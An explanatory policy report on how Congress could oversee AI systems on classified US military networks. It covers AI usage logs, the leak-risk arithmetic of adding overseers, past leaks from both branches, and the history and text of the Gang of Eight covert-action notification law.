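# Leak Risk and Limited Notification in the Oversight of Sensitive Government AI

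## What overseers of classified AI use would need to see

Limited notification is the practice of telling a few named overseers about a sensitive government activity instead of the whole committee responsible for it. American presidents have long used it for covert operations. The best-known example is the Gang of Eight, a group of congressional leaders who are told about the most sensitive operations. The argument for limited notification is that secret work needs a check from outside the chain of command, but every extra person who learns a secret could leak it. A secret's leak surface is all the people, copies and systems through which it could get out. A short list of overseers keeps that surface small, but it also means that fewer people examine the activity.

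The US military now runs language models, AI systems that read and write text, on its classified networks. Such systems can keep an AI log, a stored record of who asked what, which files the system read, what it answered and what actions it took. An overseer could use the log to see how officials reached a decision, in more detail than any account the officials might give afterwards. A foreign intelligence service would find the log just as useful.

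### Secrets and the people who may know them

The US government classifies secrets at three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Under the presidential order behind the system, information is confidential if its release could damage national security, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. A person needs a clearance to read material at a given level, which the government grants after a background investigation.

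To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. An analyst who studies North Korean missiles is not entitled to see files about Iranian banks, whatever her clearance. For the most sensitive information, an agency adds a compartment, which is a closed list of the people allowed to see it. Compartments limit what one spy or careless employee can give away, but they also limit how many people could notice a mistake.

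Members of Congress go through no background investigation, because their election makes them eligible to see classified information, but the committee employees who do the technical and legal work of oversight need clearances like anyone else. In practice, the executive branch mostly decides who in Congress needs to know what, so the agencies being overseen strongly influence what their overseers see.

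### Who checks secret work, and with what power

Committees of Congress do most of the checking. The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee for the spy agencies and an armed services committee for the military, and the appropriations committees control the money. Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency head. They have cleared staff and a legal right to records, though the law lets the defense secretary halt an inquiry on national security grounds, after which the inspector general must inform Congress within 30 days. Courts have a narrower role. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on certain kinds of surveillance before it begins. Ordinary courts consider a secret program only when somebody sues over it, and the government can then ask the judge to keep state secrets out of the case.

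These bodies hold different powers, and arguments about oversight often fail to distinguish them. Notification means an overseer learns that an activity exists. Access means the overseer can see what people did, through a briefing, a document or a log. Approval power means the overseer can stop the activity by withholding consent. The surveillance court has that power over the surveillance that comes before it. The intelligence committees cannot veto a covert action, although Congress can pass a law against it or refuse to fund it.

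A dispute from the summer of 2026 shows how little overseers can learn from notification. On May 1 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight, including changes proposed during negotiation. She also asked whether the military used AI at any stage of choosing targets, and how it checked the accuracy of the AI's output. Warren is a declared critic of the department's AI policy, and her letter also argues against it. Still, a senator on the responsible committee was having to ask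 for contract terms, which reveal much less about how the AI is used than records of its use would.

### One log entry, line by line

A log can record the user's typed request (the prompt), the files the system retrieved to answer it, the answer, the user's name and the time. Many systems can also take actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, and the log then lists each of these "tool calls". The entry below is invented, and a real one would be longer and harder to read.

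| Line | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 1. Time | Tuesday, 02:10 to 02:16 |
| 2. User | An intelligence analyst, by name and unit |
| 3. Model | Name and version of the language model |
| 4. First request | Asks whether an arms broker will be at a dockside warehouse on Thursday night, and for a draft nominating him as a target |
| 5. Files retrieved | Transcript of a call on the broker's brother's phone, pointing to Thursday; report from the night guard, a paid informant, that the broker comes only on Wednesdays |
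| 6. Tool call | Search of purchased phone-location data near the warehouse: 212 phones, three belonging to Americans |
| 7. First answer | Reports conflict; no confirmation for Thursday |
| 8. Second request | Asks for a new draft without the guard's report |
| 9. Second answer | Presence on Thursday "likely"; nomination drafted |
| 10. Action | Draft sent to the approving officer at 02:15, approved at 02:16 |

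Suppose the broker's friends obtain this entry on Wednesday. Line 4 reveals the target and the timing, so the broker stays at home. Line 5 does more damage because it exposes the guard, who may be killed within the week, and the tapped phone, which the family can now use to plant false conversations. Line 2 names an analyst they can bribe or threaten, and line 6 gives them a reason to leave phones behind.

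Lines 7 to 9 show a weakness in both the model and the way its user works with it. Once the analyst removed the contrary report, the model moved from "no confirmation" to "likely" based on a single phone call. A hostile intelligence service that saw this would know how little false evidence it had to supply, and it could learn from line 3 which model to practice on.

An overseer would care most about those same lines, but for another reason. Only the log records the order of events. The finished nomination omits the guard's report, and the officer who approved it saw "likely" and could not have known that the model had first declined to confirm anything. The log also shows that the search picked up three Americans' phones, which may trigger privacy rules, and that the human check of the model's draft took about a minute. An overseer could ask whether the officer already knew the case, since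 a minute may have been enough if so.

An overseer needs much of what an enemy wants to know, but not all of it. For example, an inspector can establish that the analyst dropped a contrary report without learning that the report came from a warehouse guard. But masking such details takes skilled labor, and an inspector trying to judge whether the guard was a reliable source will soon want to see them.

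### How a log differs from a briefing

Overseers of secret programs have traditionally learned much of what they know from spoken briefings. An official describes the program in a secure room and answers questions. The overseers leave with only what they remember, and any notes they take stay in a safe. If one of them talks to a reporter, the reporter gets a paraphrase, which the government can decline to confirm.

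A leaked log is a verbatim record, and outsiders can check its details against events. It is also easy to copy, since ten million entries of ten kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive.

The log's detail makes it dangerous if leaked, but also useful to overseers. In a briefing, the briefer chooses what to mention, and an overseer can ask only about what she already suspects. With a searchable log, she could look for every case in which a user told the model to ignore a report, and count them. A log is harder to slant than a briefing, but an agency can still hand over a flattering sample or switch off part of the recording, and the log won't include orders given aloud.

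The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document from the military's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The document, released after the outlet sued, calls for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom turn down a request. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final text. OpenAI says it rejected the wording. The government blacked out the whole corresponding passage in the update that extends the deal to classified networks. Outsiders can't tell from these documents how often the military's models refuse requests, but someone with the logs could work it out in an afternoon.

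The volume of prompts is a separate difficulty. The Department of War's May 1 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reports more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. The release gives no such figure for classified networks. But at one minute per prompt, one person would need about 83 working years to read ten million prompts. Eight legislators could not read a log of that size and would have to rely on samples, software or staff.

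### The models on classified networks in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier AI model in classified government use. In February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department and other security agencies used it extensively, for intelligence analysis among other things. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". That account of Claude's use is now out of date, because when talks failed the department labeled the company a supply chain risk and began moving its work elsewhere.

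Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The litigation did not reverse the move. A federal judge overturned the designation in late August, according to The Intercept, but the department had relied on two separate laws, and an appeals court ruled in its favor a month later (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In early October, a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the software contractor Palantir, confirmed the replacement a week later (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced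 Anthropic’s AI*).

The clearest evidence about what replaced Claude concerns Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to analyze intelligence data. Michael told reporters that Maven's users now work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The evidence beyond Maven is less complete. The May agreements cover SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and they extend to Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 handles information up to secret and Level 7 is for more sensitive material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). An agreement to deploy doesn't prove that a given model is running, and some publicity concerns other networks. For example, the military version of ChatGPT that Tucker (2026) covered in August, in *The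 US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, is approved only for unclassified work.

It is harder to establish who can read the logs than which models produce them. The department controls its networks, so its own administrators and security staff can presumably read them. Claude ran on the classified networks through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which operated the software platform and the cloud that hosted it (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear how much of the logs these contractors' cleared employees could read.

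Anthropic and OpenAI have described very different levels of access to their models once the Pentagon deploys them. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into its models after deployment and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment in which the company runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and keeps cleared employees "in the loop". A classifier has to process a request to flag it, so OpenAI's systems must receive at least some of the traffic. The statement does not specify whether a flagged request goes to OpenAI's staff, the department or both, or who can open the stored logs later. It also dates from February and March, and Warren was still asking in July whether the May terms were the same.

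The contract language OpenAI published gives no congressional committee or inspector general a right to the logs. The department also promised a working group on AI, made up of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials. A source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called safe infrastructure and oversight "on the back end" of deployed models "the whole game", and the published terms leave that oversight to the department and its suppliers.

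If others are to share in the oversight, someone must decide who sees how much, and when. The overseers could range from two committee leaders to a full committee with its staff, and what they see could range from a bare notice that a model helped choose a target to the complete log. Timing matters just as much. In the invented case, an overseer who read the entry on Wednesday could have asked about the missing report before anyone acted on the nomination, but a leak would have put the guard in the most danger then. A year later, the guard might be safe in another country and the overseer could read every line at far less risk, but it would be too late to change what happened on Thursday.

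## How the chance of a leak grows with each added reader

The argument for a short list of overseers is partly arithmetic. Suppose that everyone who reads a secret has the same small probability, p, of leaking it within a year, and that no reader's behavior affects another's. One reader keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. Two readers both keep it with probability (1 − p)^2, and n readers all keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them leaks is what remains:

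chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, the chance that any one reader leaks in a given year. If p were 0.5 percent, for illustration, and readers leaked independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 3.9 percent with eight readers, as in the Gang of Eight, and 45.2 percent with 120.

The 120 stands for the House and Senate intelligence committees and their staffs. The House committee had 27 members in June 2025, according to the letterhead of its chair and senior Democrat (Crawford and Himes, 2025), and the Senate committee had 17. The remaining 76 are a guess at the number of staff. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains how the two chambers clear their employees but gives no headcount for either committee.

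### The people who already know

Those numbers favor a short list, but they leave out everyone who knew the secret before Congress did. An operation has planners, analysts, lawyers and technicians, and an AI log has administrators. If 200 such insiders each also have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak within a year is 63.3 percent before any overseer is told. Adding eight overseers raises it to 64.7 percent, and adding 120 instead raises it to 79.9 percent.

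| Insiders | No overseers | 8 overseers | 120 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% | 45.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 50.4% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 64.7% | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

Overseers can only spoil a secret that the insiders would otherwise have kept. With m insiders who each leak at rate p, and n overseers who each leak at rate q, the overseers add

(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

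to the yearly risk. The first factor is the chance that all the insiders stay silent. It is 90 percent for 20 insiders, 37 percent for 200 and under 1 percent for 1,000. A short list in Congress can therefore do a good deal for a secret that 20 officials hold, and almost nothing for one that a thousand hold. Which of these describes the AI logs on the Pentagon's classified networks is not public.

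The overseers' leak rate, q, can matter more than their number. If the 200 insiders stay at 0.5 percent, eight leaders who each have a 5 percent chance of leaking each year add 12.4 percentage points to the risk, while 120 people who each have a 0.05 percent chance add 2.1. So a government that wants to justify the short list on security grounds has to show that the insiders are few, or that overseers leak more often than insiders do.

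### An attempt to measure p

The best-known estimate of p comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in PLoS ONE. Grimes wanted to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have been exposed long ago. He took three real secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each secret, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out, then solved for p.

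| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

If Grimes's lowest estimate were right, oversight by whole committees would carry almost no risk of a leak. At that estimate, he calculated, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. For 120 readers, the chance of a leak is 45.2 percent at the illustrative p, 2.9 percent at his highest estimate and 0.05 percent at his lowest.

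The 30,000 for PRISM in the second column is the NSA's entire staff, and few of them can have known about the program. Grimes acknowledged this and chose large numbers to make p a minimum. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the true number could have been in the hundreds or the tens. If 30 people knew, Grimes's own method gives a p of 0.4 percent, about a thousand times his figure and close to the illustrative one.

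The choice of cases also creates a bias in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that never did. A sample of only exposed secrets makes people look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his generous headcounts outweighed it. Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together, since researchers published the Tuskegee results in medical journals while the NSA guarded PRISM closely.

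Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation. The error affected only groups whose size changes over time, so it does not change the estimates in the table, but those estimates are still far too imprecise for planning. The formula is useful for comparing one arrangement with another, but a leak forecast made with it depends mostly on the chosen value of p.

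### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption to fail is that readers decide independently whether to leak, because readers of the same log may share the same alarm about it. If eight overseers would either all leak or all stay silent, the chance of a leak drops from 3.9 percent to 0.5 percent, the same as for a single reader. But a program that most of its readers consider illegal will also raise p for every reader at once, including insiders.

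The formula also keeps the insiders' p fixed as overseers join, which may be its worst fault. In two of Grimes's three cases, the man who exposed the secret had first complained to his superiors. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters inside the FBI, and Peter Buxtun of the Public Health Service went to the press after managers failed to take his worries about Tuskegee seriously. An outside overseer with the power to act might have made both leaks unnecessary. With 200 insiders and the same starting p for everyone, eight overseers would add no net risk if their presence made the insiders 4 percent less likely to leak, which seems quite achievable. With 120 overseers, the insiders' p would have to fall by 60 percent, which doesn't seem achievable.

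People also differ in what they stand to gain or lose by leaking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members lose little by defecting and gain a lot. A clerk with a pension and a senator with a national audience have different incentives. The length of the list also affects the risk of being caught, because investigators can question eight suspects in a week but can't do much with 320. If fear of being caught deters people from leaking, p rises as the list grows, and the formula understates the danger of long lists. This applies only to deliberate leaks, since fear doesn't prevent accidents.

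A count of readers can also understate the risk of a leak because it leaves out copies. If eight legislators read a log at one terminal in a secure room, eight more people could leak it. If the agency instead sends each of them a copy, the log could also leak from eight safes or servers, or through the people who maintain them. A foreign intelligence service may find a server easier to compromise than a legislator.

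The formula also counts a leaked paraphrase of one briefing the same as a leaked copy of a complete AI log, although the log might expose hundreds of informants. A better measure would multiply the chance of each kind of leak by the harm it does. By that measure, many overseers who see masked entries could add less expected harm than one administrator with the full file.

The length of time a secret must be kept affects the chance of a leak more than any of these. With eight readers, the chance grows from 3.9 percent in one year to 33 percent over ten. With 120 readers, it is about 1 percent over a single week, if p is spread evenly through the year. It probably isn't, because reporters call most when an operation is imminent. Still, many secrets only need to last until the operation is over.

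### Leaks from the executive branch

Most leaks to the press seem to come from the upper ranks of the executive branch, although presidents who restrict what Congress hears usually justify it by saying that Congress leaks. The fullest account is Pozen's *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013). Pozen, a law professor who had worked at the State Department, interviewed about two dozen current and former officials. He cites a Senate Intelligence Committee study that found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers during the first half of 1986 and attributed 9 percent of them to Congress. The committee stood to benefit from that result and never published the study. But a Harvard survey from the same decade also suggests that many leaks come from senior officials. Of the current and former senior officials who answered, 42 percent said they had leaked to the press at least once, though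 the survey did not ask whether the information was classified.

The formula requires a leak rate per reader, which neither figure gives. If members of Congress and their staffs made up 3 percent of the people who knew the secrets those newspapers published, and the executive branch supplied the rest of the leaks, then Congress leaked about three times as often per person as the executive branch. If they made up 20 percent, Congress leaked less than half as often. Nobody knows the actual share, so the 1986 study can't show whether adding an overseer is riskier than adding an official.

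Pozen mainly tries to explain why the leaking continues. The government had brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in its history, and he estimates that indictments followed fewer than 0.3 percent of the leaks that agencies had referred to prosecutors or otherwise documented. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch. Pozen thinks senior officials also prefer not to punish leaks because they find them useful, for example to test an idea on the public or to win an argument with another department. Many disclosures fall between an authorized "plant" and a true leak, and he calls these "pleaks". Sagar (2013), replying to him, put more weight on legal, technological and political obstacles to enforcement. On either account, the threat of punishment does little to deter senior officials. If Pozen is right, some of the executive's leaking is by choice, and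 shutting out Congress would not reduce it. He also thinks most leakers are not trying to report wrongdoing, which limits how many leaks a good overseer could prevent.

The largest leaks have come from much lower down. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge number of the agency's files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman who worked on computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. Pozen observes that senior officials seldom need to hand over documents, since reporters believe them without any. Junior staff with system access can copy documents in bulk, which is the main danger with an AI log. None of the three was an overseer, and a shorter notification list in Congress would not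 have stopped them.

A short list of readers doesn't prevent accidental disclosures. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had about 20 members, nearly all of them among the most senior officials in the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the timing of air strikes on Yemen in the chat before they took place. The administration said that nothing in the chat was classified.

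### Leaks from Congress

Members of Congress have also leaked information. In 1987 Senator Patrick Leahy acknowledged that he had let a reporter see an unpublished draft report on the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. The draft was unclassified, but he had given up his seat on the Intelligence Committee over the disclosure. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to two killings, including that of an American. The House ethics committee did not punish Torricelli, but the State Department official who had informed him lost his security clearance.

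The FBI investigated Senator Richard Shelby after news reports in June 2002 quoted messages that the NSA had intercepted the day before the September 11 attacks. Shelby denied being the source, the Justice Department brought no charges, and the Senate ethics committee dropped the matter. In 2018 James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's longtime director of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

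Leahy and Shelby had both been vice chairs of the Senate committee, which put them in the Gang of Eight. Neither affair involved a secret reserved for the eight, but both show that even members of the smallest list in Congress can be suspected of leaking. A small committee of Dutch party leaders has also had a leak. Pozen reports a finding by the legal scholar Kathleen Clark that members of Congress are considerably more likely than their staffs to reveal classified information. If so, a rule that admits leaders but excludes their staff loses the staff's expertise while still sharing secrets with the group more likely to leak them.

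The security rules are also stricter for staff than for members. According to the Congressional Research Service, each House member may have at most two cleared personal aides, and those aides can't receive the most tightly compartmented intelligence. Staff who break the rules can lose their clearances and their jobs. House members swear an oath of secrecy, but senators do not, and a member suspected of leaking answers mainly to an ethics committee of colleagues.

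These cases, from both branches, are a poor sample. They leave out leaks that nobody traced and secrets that were kept. Officials rarely investigate a disclosure that their own superiors wanted. The Justice Department, which decides whom to pursue, belongs to the executive branch and has more reason to suspect Congress than to suspect the White House. Leaks to the press are also easier to notice than leaks to a foreign intelligence service, which will keep quiet about a secret log it obtains. The most harmful leaks may therefore be the least likely to enter the record. Aldrich Ames, for example, sold the CIA's secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994.

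### The Iran assessment of June 2025

On June 21, 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said that they had been "obliterated". Three days later, *The New York Times* and CNN reported that a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had found more limited damage. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the White House planned to share less classified information with Congress in response.

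Its reasoning was based on timing. Shafaq News' *Trump to limit Congress access after Iran strike report leak* (2025) relayed a senior official's claim to CNN that the report had leaked shortly after it went onto CAPNET that Monday night. CAPNET is the system that carries classified documents to Congress. Good Morning America noted that the administration had not publicly identified CAPNET as the source. House Speaker Mike Johnson still blamed Democrats in Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025), while Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asked what Trump was hiding.

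The timing is weak evidence because the bombing took place only two days before the upload, so the executive branch's readers had barely had the assessment longer than Congress had. The timing would count for more if officials had held the report for months without incident and then lost control of it within a day of sharing it. On June 27, Crawford and Himes, the House committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat, wrote jointly that they knew of no evidence about who the source was. They asked for an investigation, promised to review their committee's own controls, and said they expected the intelligence agencies to keep sharing information, as the law requires.

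The restriction harmed oversight no matter who leaked the document. The document contradicted the president's public account of a military operation, and reports of that kind are among the most useful an overseer can get. Krishnamoorthi (2025), a Democrat on the House committee, protested to Trump that the plan threatened Congress's ability to oversee the executive.

### Disclosure under the Speech or Debate Clause

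The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives members of Congress a protection that executive officials lack. Nobody may question members "in any other Place" about their speeches and debates. The clause's main purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017), is to protect the legislature's independence from the executive and the courts.

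In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest in its record. The government was in court at the time, trying to stop newspapers from printing them. A grand jury then summoned one of Gravel's aides. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected both men for what they did at the hearing, but did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. *Deschler's Precedents*, the House's compilation of its precedents, treats the ruling as a limit on which activities count as legislative.

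A senator is immune from prosecution for revealing a secret program on the Senate floor, but not for telling a reporter about it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the immunity is absolute for legislative acts, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not cover a member's communications with the public.

Some people value the clause as a check on secret government. Officials who brief eight leaders on an illegal program know that any of the eight could expose it without going to prison, which might make officials more careful about what they start. But the immunity protects reckless disclosures as fully as justified ones, though each chamber can still discipline or expel its members. Members rarely use the immunity to disclose secrets. In 2014 campaigners urged Senator Mark Udall, who had just lost his seat, to read the Intelligence Committee's secret report on CIA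 interrogations into the record, but the committee published a summary that December instead. A member who did disclose a secret this way would also have to consider colleagues, because the executive can respond by telling all of them less. The White House was ready to do that in June 2025, before anyone had identified the leaker.

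## The Gang of Eight rule for covert action

Since 1980, federal law has let presidents report a covert action to eight members of Congress instead of to both intelligence committees. A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role, such as arming a rebel group through middlemen. The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Some proposals for overseeing military and intelligence AI borrow from this law.

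### From eight committees to eight people

Until the 1970s, a president could plausibly deny knowing what the CIA did in secret. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which Congress enacted on December 30, 1974, ended that deniability. According to Johnson's *National Security Intelligence in a Democratic Framework*, it required the president to formally approve every covert action and report the approval, known as a finding, to Congress.

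As many as eight committees received these reports, but fewer people could leak them than that suggests. *The Agency and the Hill*, a CIA history by L. Britt Snider, describes oral and often cursory briefings for each committee's chair, senior minority member and one or two staff, who could not tell anyone else. Across eight committees, that makes 24 to 32 people. None of them could follow up on what they heard, and a former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later called them "established eunuchs".

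President Carter told no congressional committee about two 1980 rescue operations in Iran until each was over. Iranian students had seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and six Americans had escaped and hidden in the homes of Canadian diplomats. In January, a CIA team posing as a Hollywood film crew got the six out of the country. In April, a military mission to rescue the Americans held hostage failed in the Iranian desert, where a helicopter hit a refueling aircraft and killed American servicemen.

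Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. He suggested that in future a president could tell a special group of five or seven, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, a senior Republican on the same committee disagreed. He said "To hell with the Congress" and argued that telling more people put more lives in danger.

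The Senate was already considering an oversight bill that would require advance notice of covert actions to both intelligence committees. The Carter administration had opposed that requirement and wanted to keep the Hughes-Ryan standard of "timely" notice, which could come after the event. On May 6, less than two weeks after the failed rescue, the Senate committee adopted a clause from Senator Daniel Inouye that allowed notice to only eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The administration supported the amended bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980) explains that the clause would protect secrecy in rare, very sensitive cases and let congressional leaders "share the President's burden". The act passed later that year and also cut the number of committees receiving reports to two.

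### Iran-Contra and the 1991 law

The 1980 act also covered cases in which the president gave no advance notice, even to the eight. He then had to inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he had not given notice earlier, but the act did not define "timely".

In August 1985 President Reagan approved an Israeli sale of American antitank missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The CIA helped move a second shipment in November. Its deputy director, John McMahon, learned of the flight afterwards and insisted on a finding. On December 5 Reagan signed one that retroactively approved the shipment. He ordered the CIA not to tell the committees, because he feared they would object and the finding would leak. In a second finding, on January 17, 1986, he authorized future sales and told the CIA to stay silent until he said otherwise.

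Several months later, CIA Director William Casey reportedly signed an agreement with the leaders of the Senate committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). In it, he promised them advance notice whenever an operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time, but he did not tell them about Iran.

Congress learned of the sales after a Lebanese newspaper, *Al-Shiraa*, reported them on November 3, 1986. Reagan briefed congressional leaders nine days later, 299 days after the January finding. Investigators then established that White House staff had used profits from the sales to supply the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from arming.

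Reagan could have notified only the Gang of Eight but chose not to, so the Iran-Contra affair is poor evidence about how well eight members provide oversight. It does show that letting a president notify fewer members won't persuade him to do so if he expects those members to object. The secret also got out even though he hadn't told Congress.

The majority report of the congressional investigation blamed individuals rather than the law, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*. Congress changed the law anyway, but it took almost five years. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988) set out one attempt. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign another bill in late 1990, partly because he objected to its language about withheld notice, according to a later report by the committee.

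The act Bush signed in 1991 defined covert action in statute for the first time, required written findings, and banned retroactive ones like Reagan's of December 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* quotes the report that House and Senate negotiators issued with the act. They wrote that a president should use the Gang of Eight only for a covert action of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive branch to limit who knew by the same standard. That makes sense, since telling only a few members of Congress protects little if a thousand officials know the secret. But neither expectation is in the statute, so a president can disregard both without breaking the law.

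The negotiators also said that "timely" meant "within a few days". Bush replied that he expected to meet that deadline but claimed a constitutional right to withhold notice for longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if notice was delayed beyond a few days. The statute still requires only that notice be given "in a timely fashion".

### The 2009 bill and the 2010 compromise

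In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take away the president's power to limit notice of covert actions to the Gang of Eight. Its bill would have deleted the Gang of Eight provision and had each intelligence committee write its own procedures. All committee members would have heard about covert actions unless their committee decided to limit a briefing.

On July 8 the Obama White House said it "strongly objects" and that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. It argued that the bill would undermine "a long tradition spanning decades of comity between the branches". The publication Secrecy News replied that the tradition dated only from 1980 and that Congress had already elaborated on it in 1991.

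The Senate committee let the president keep the power to notify only the eight but attached conditions. The House accepted that version, and Obama signed it in October 2010. Until then, a president who told only the eight had to state his reasons but did not have to put them in writing, and the law set no date for reconsidering the restriction. Other committee members had no statutory right to learn that a restricted finding existed.

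Congress has since made one substantive addition to the section, a 2014 requirement that presidents prepare written plans for responding if a covert action becomes public. Amendments in 2019 and 2023 realigned some margins and corrected one word, according to the official text as of April 2026.

### What the statute requires

The rule is in section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It requires the president to issue a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and state whether outsiders will too, and it can't authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. The next section of the code forbids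 spending on a covert action until a finding exists.

The president can then take one of three routes.

| | Both committees told first | Only the eight told first | Nobody told first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Written finding goes to both committees | Finding goes to the eight | No notice |
| Reasons owed | None | Written reasons for limiting access | Reasons for not giving prior notice |
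| What other committee members get | The finding | Notice that a restricted finding exists, and a general description | Full information "in a timely fashion" |
| After 180 days | No further step | Access for all members, or new reasons sent to the eight | No further step |

To limit notification to the Gang of Eight, the president must determine that restricting access is "essential" to "meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute does not define these terms or give anyone else a role in applying them. The president may include other congressional leaders, and must record which members received the finding and when, which should help settle later disputes about who knew.

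The 180-day rule lets a president keep a finding restricted indefinitely by sending new reasons about twice a year to the eight, who already know about the finding. Each statement of reasons starts another 180 days. (The 2013 report by the Congressional Research Service says that the reasons go to all committee members, but this contradicts the statute.) The other members know that the finding exists and can press for more information, but the president decides how much the "general description" reveals.

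Covert actions can grow, so the president must also report significant changes in writing to whichever group received the finding. The statute lists what he should weigh in deciding whether a change is significant, including the risk to life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage. Afghanistan shows why this requirement is needed. In January 1980 Carter signed a finding to arm the Afghan resistance with Soviet-made weapons, which hid the American role. Six years later Reagan used the same finding to send American Stinger missiles, which made the role hard to deny. Both committees had discussed the missiles for a year, but Casey briefed only their leaders and staff directors on the decision, two days after Reagan made it.

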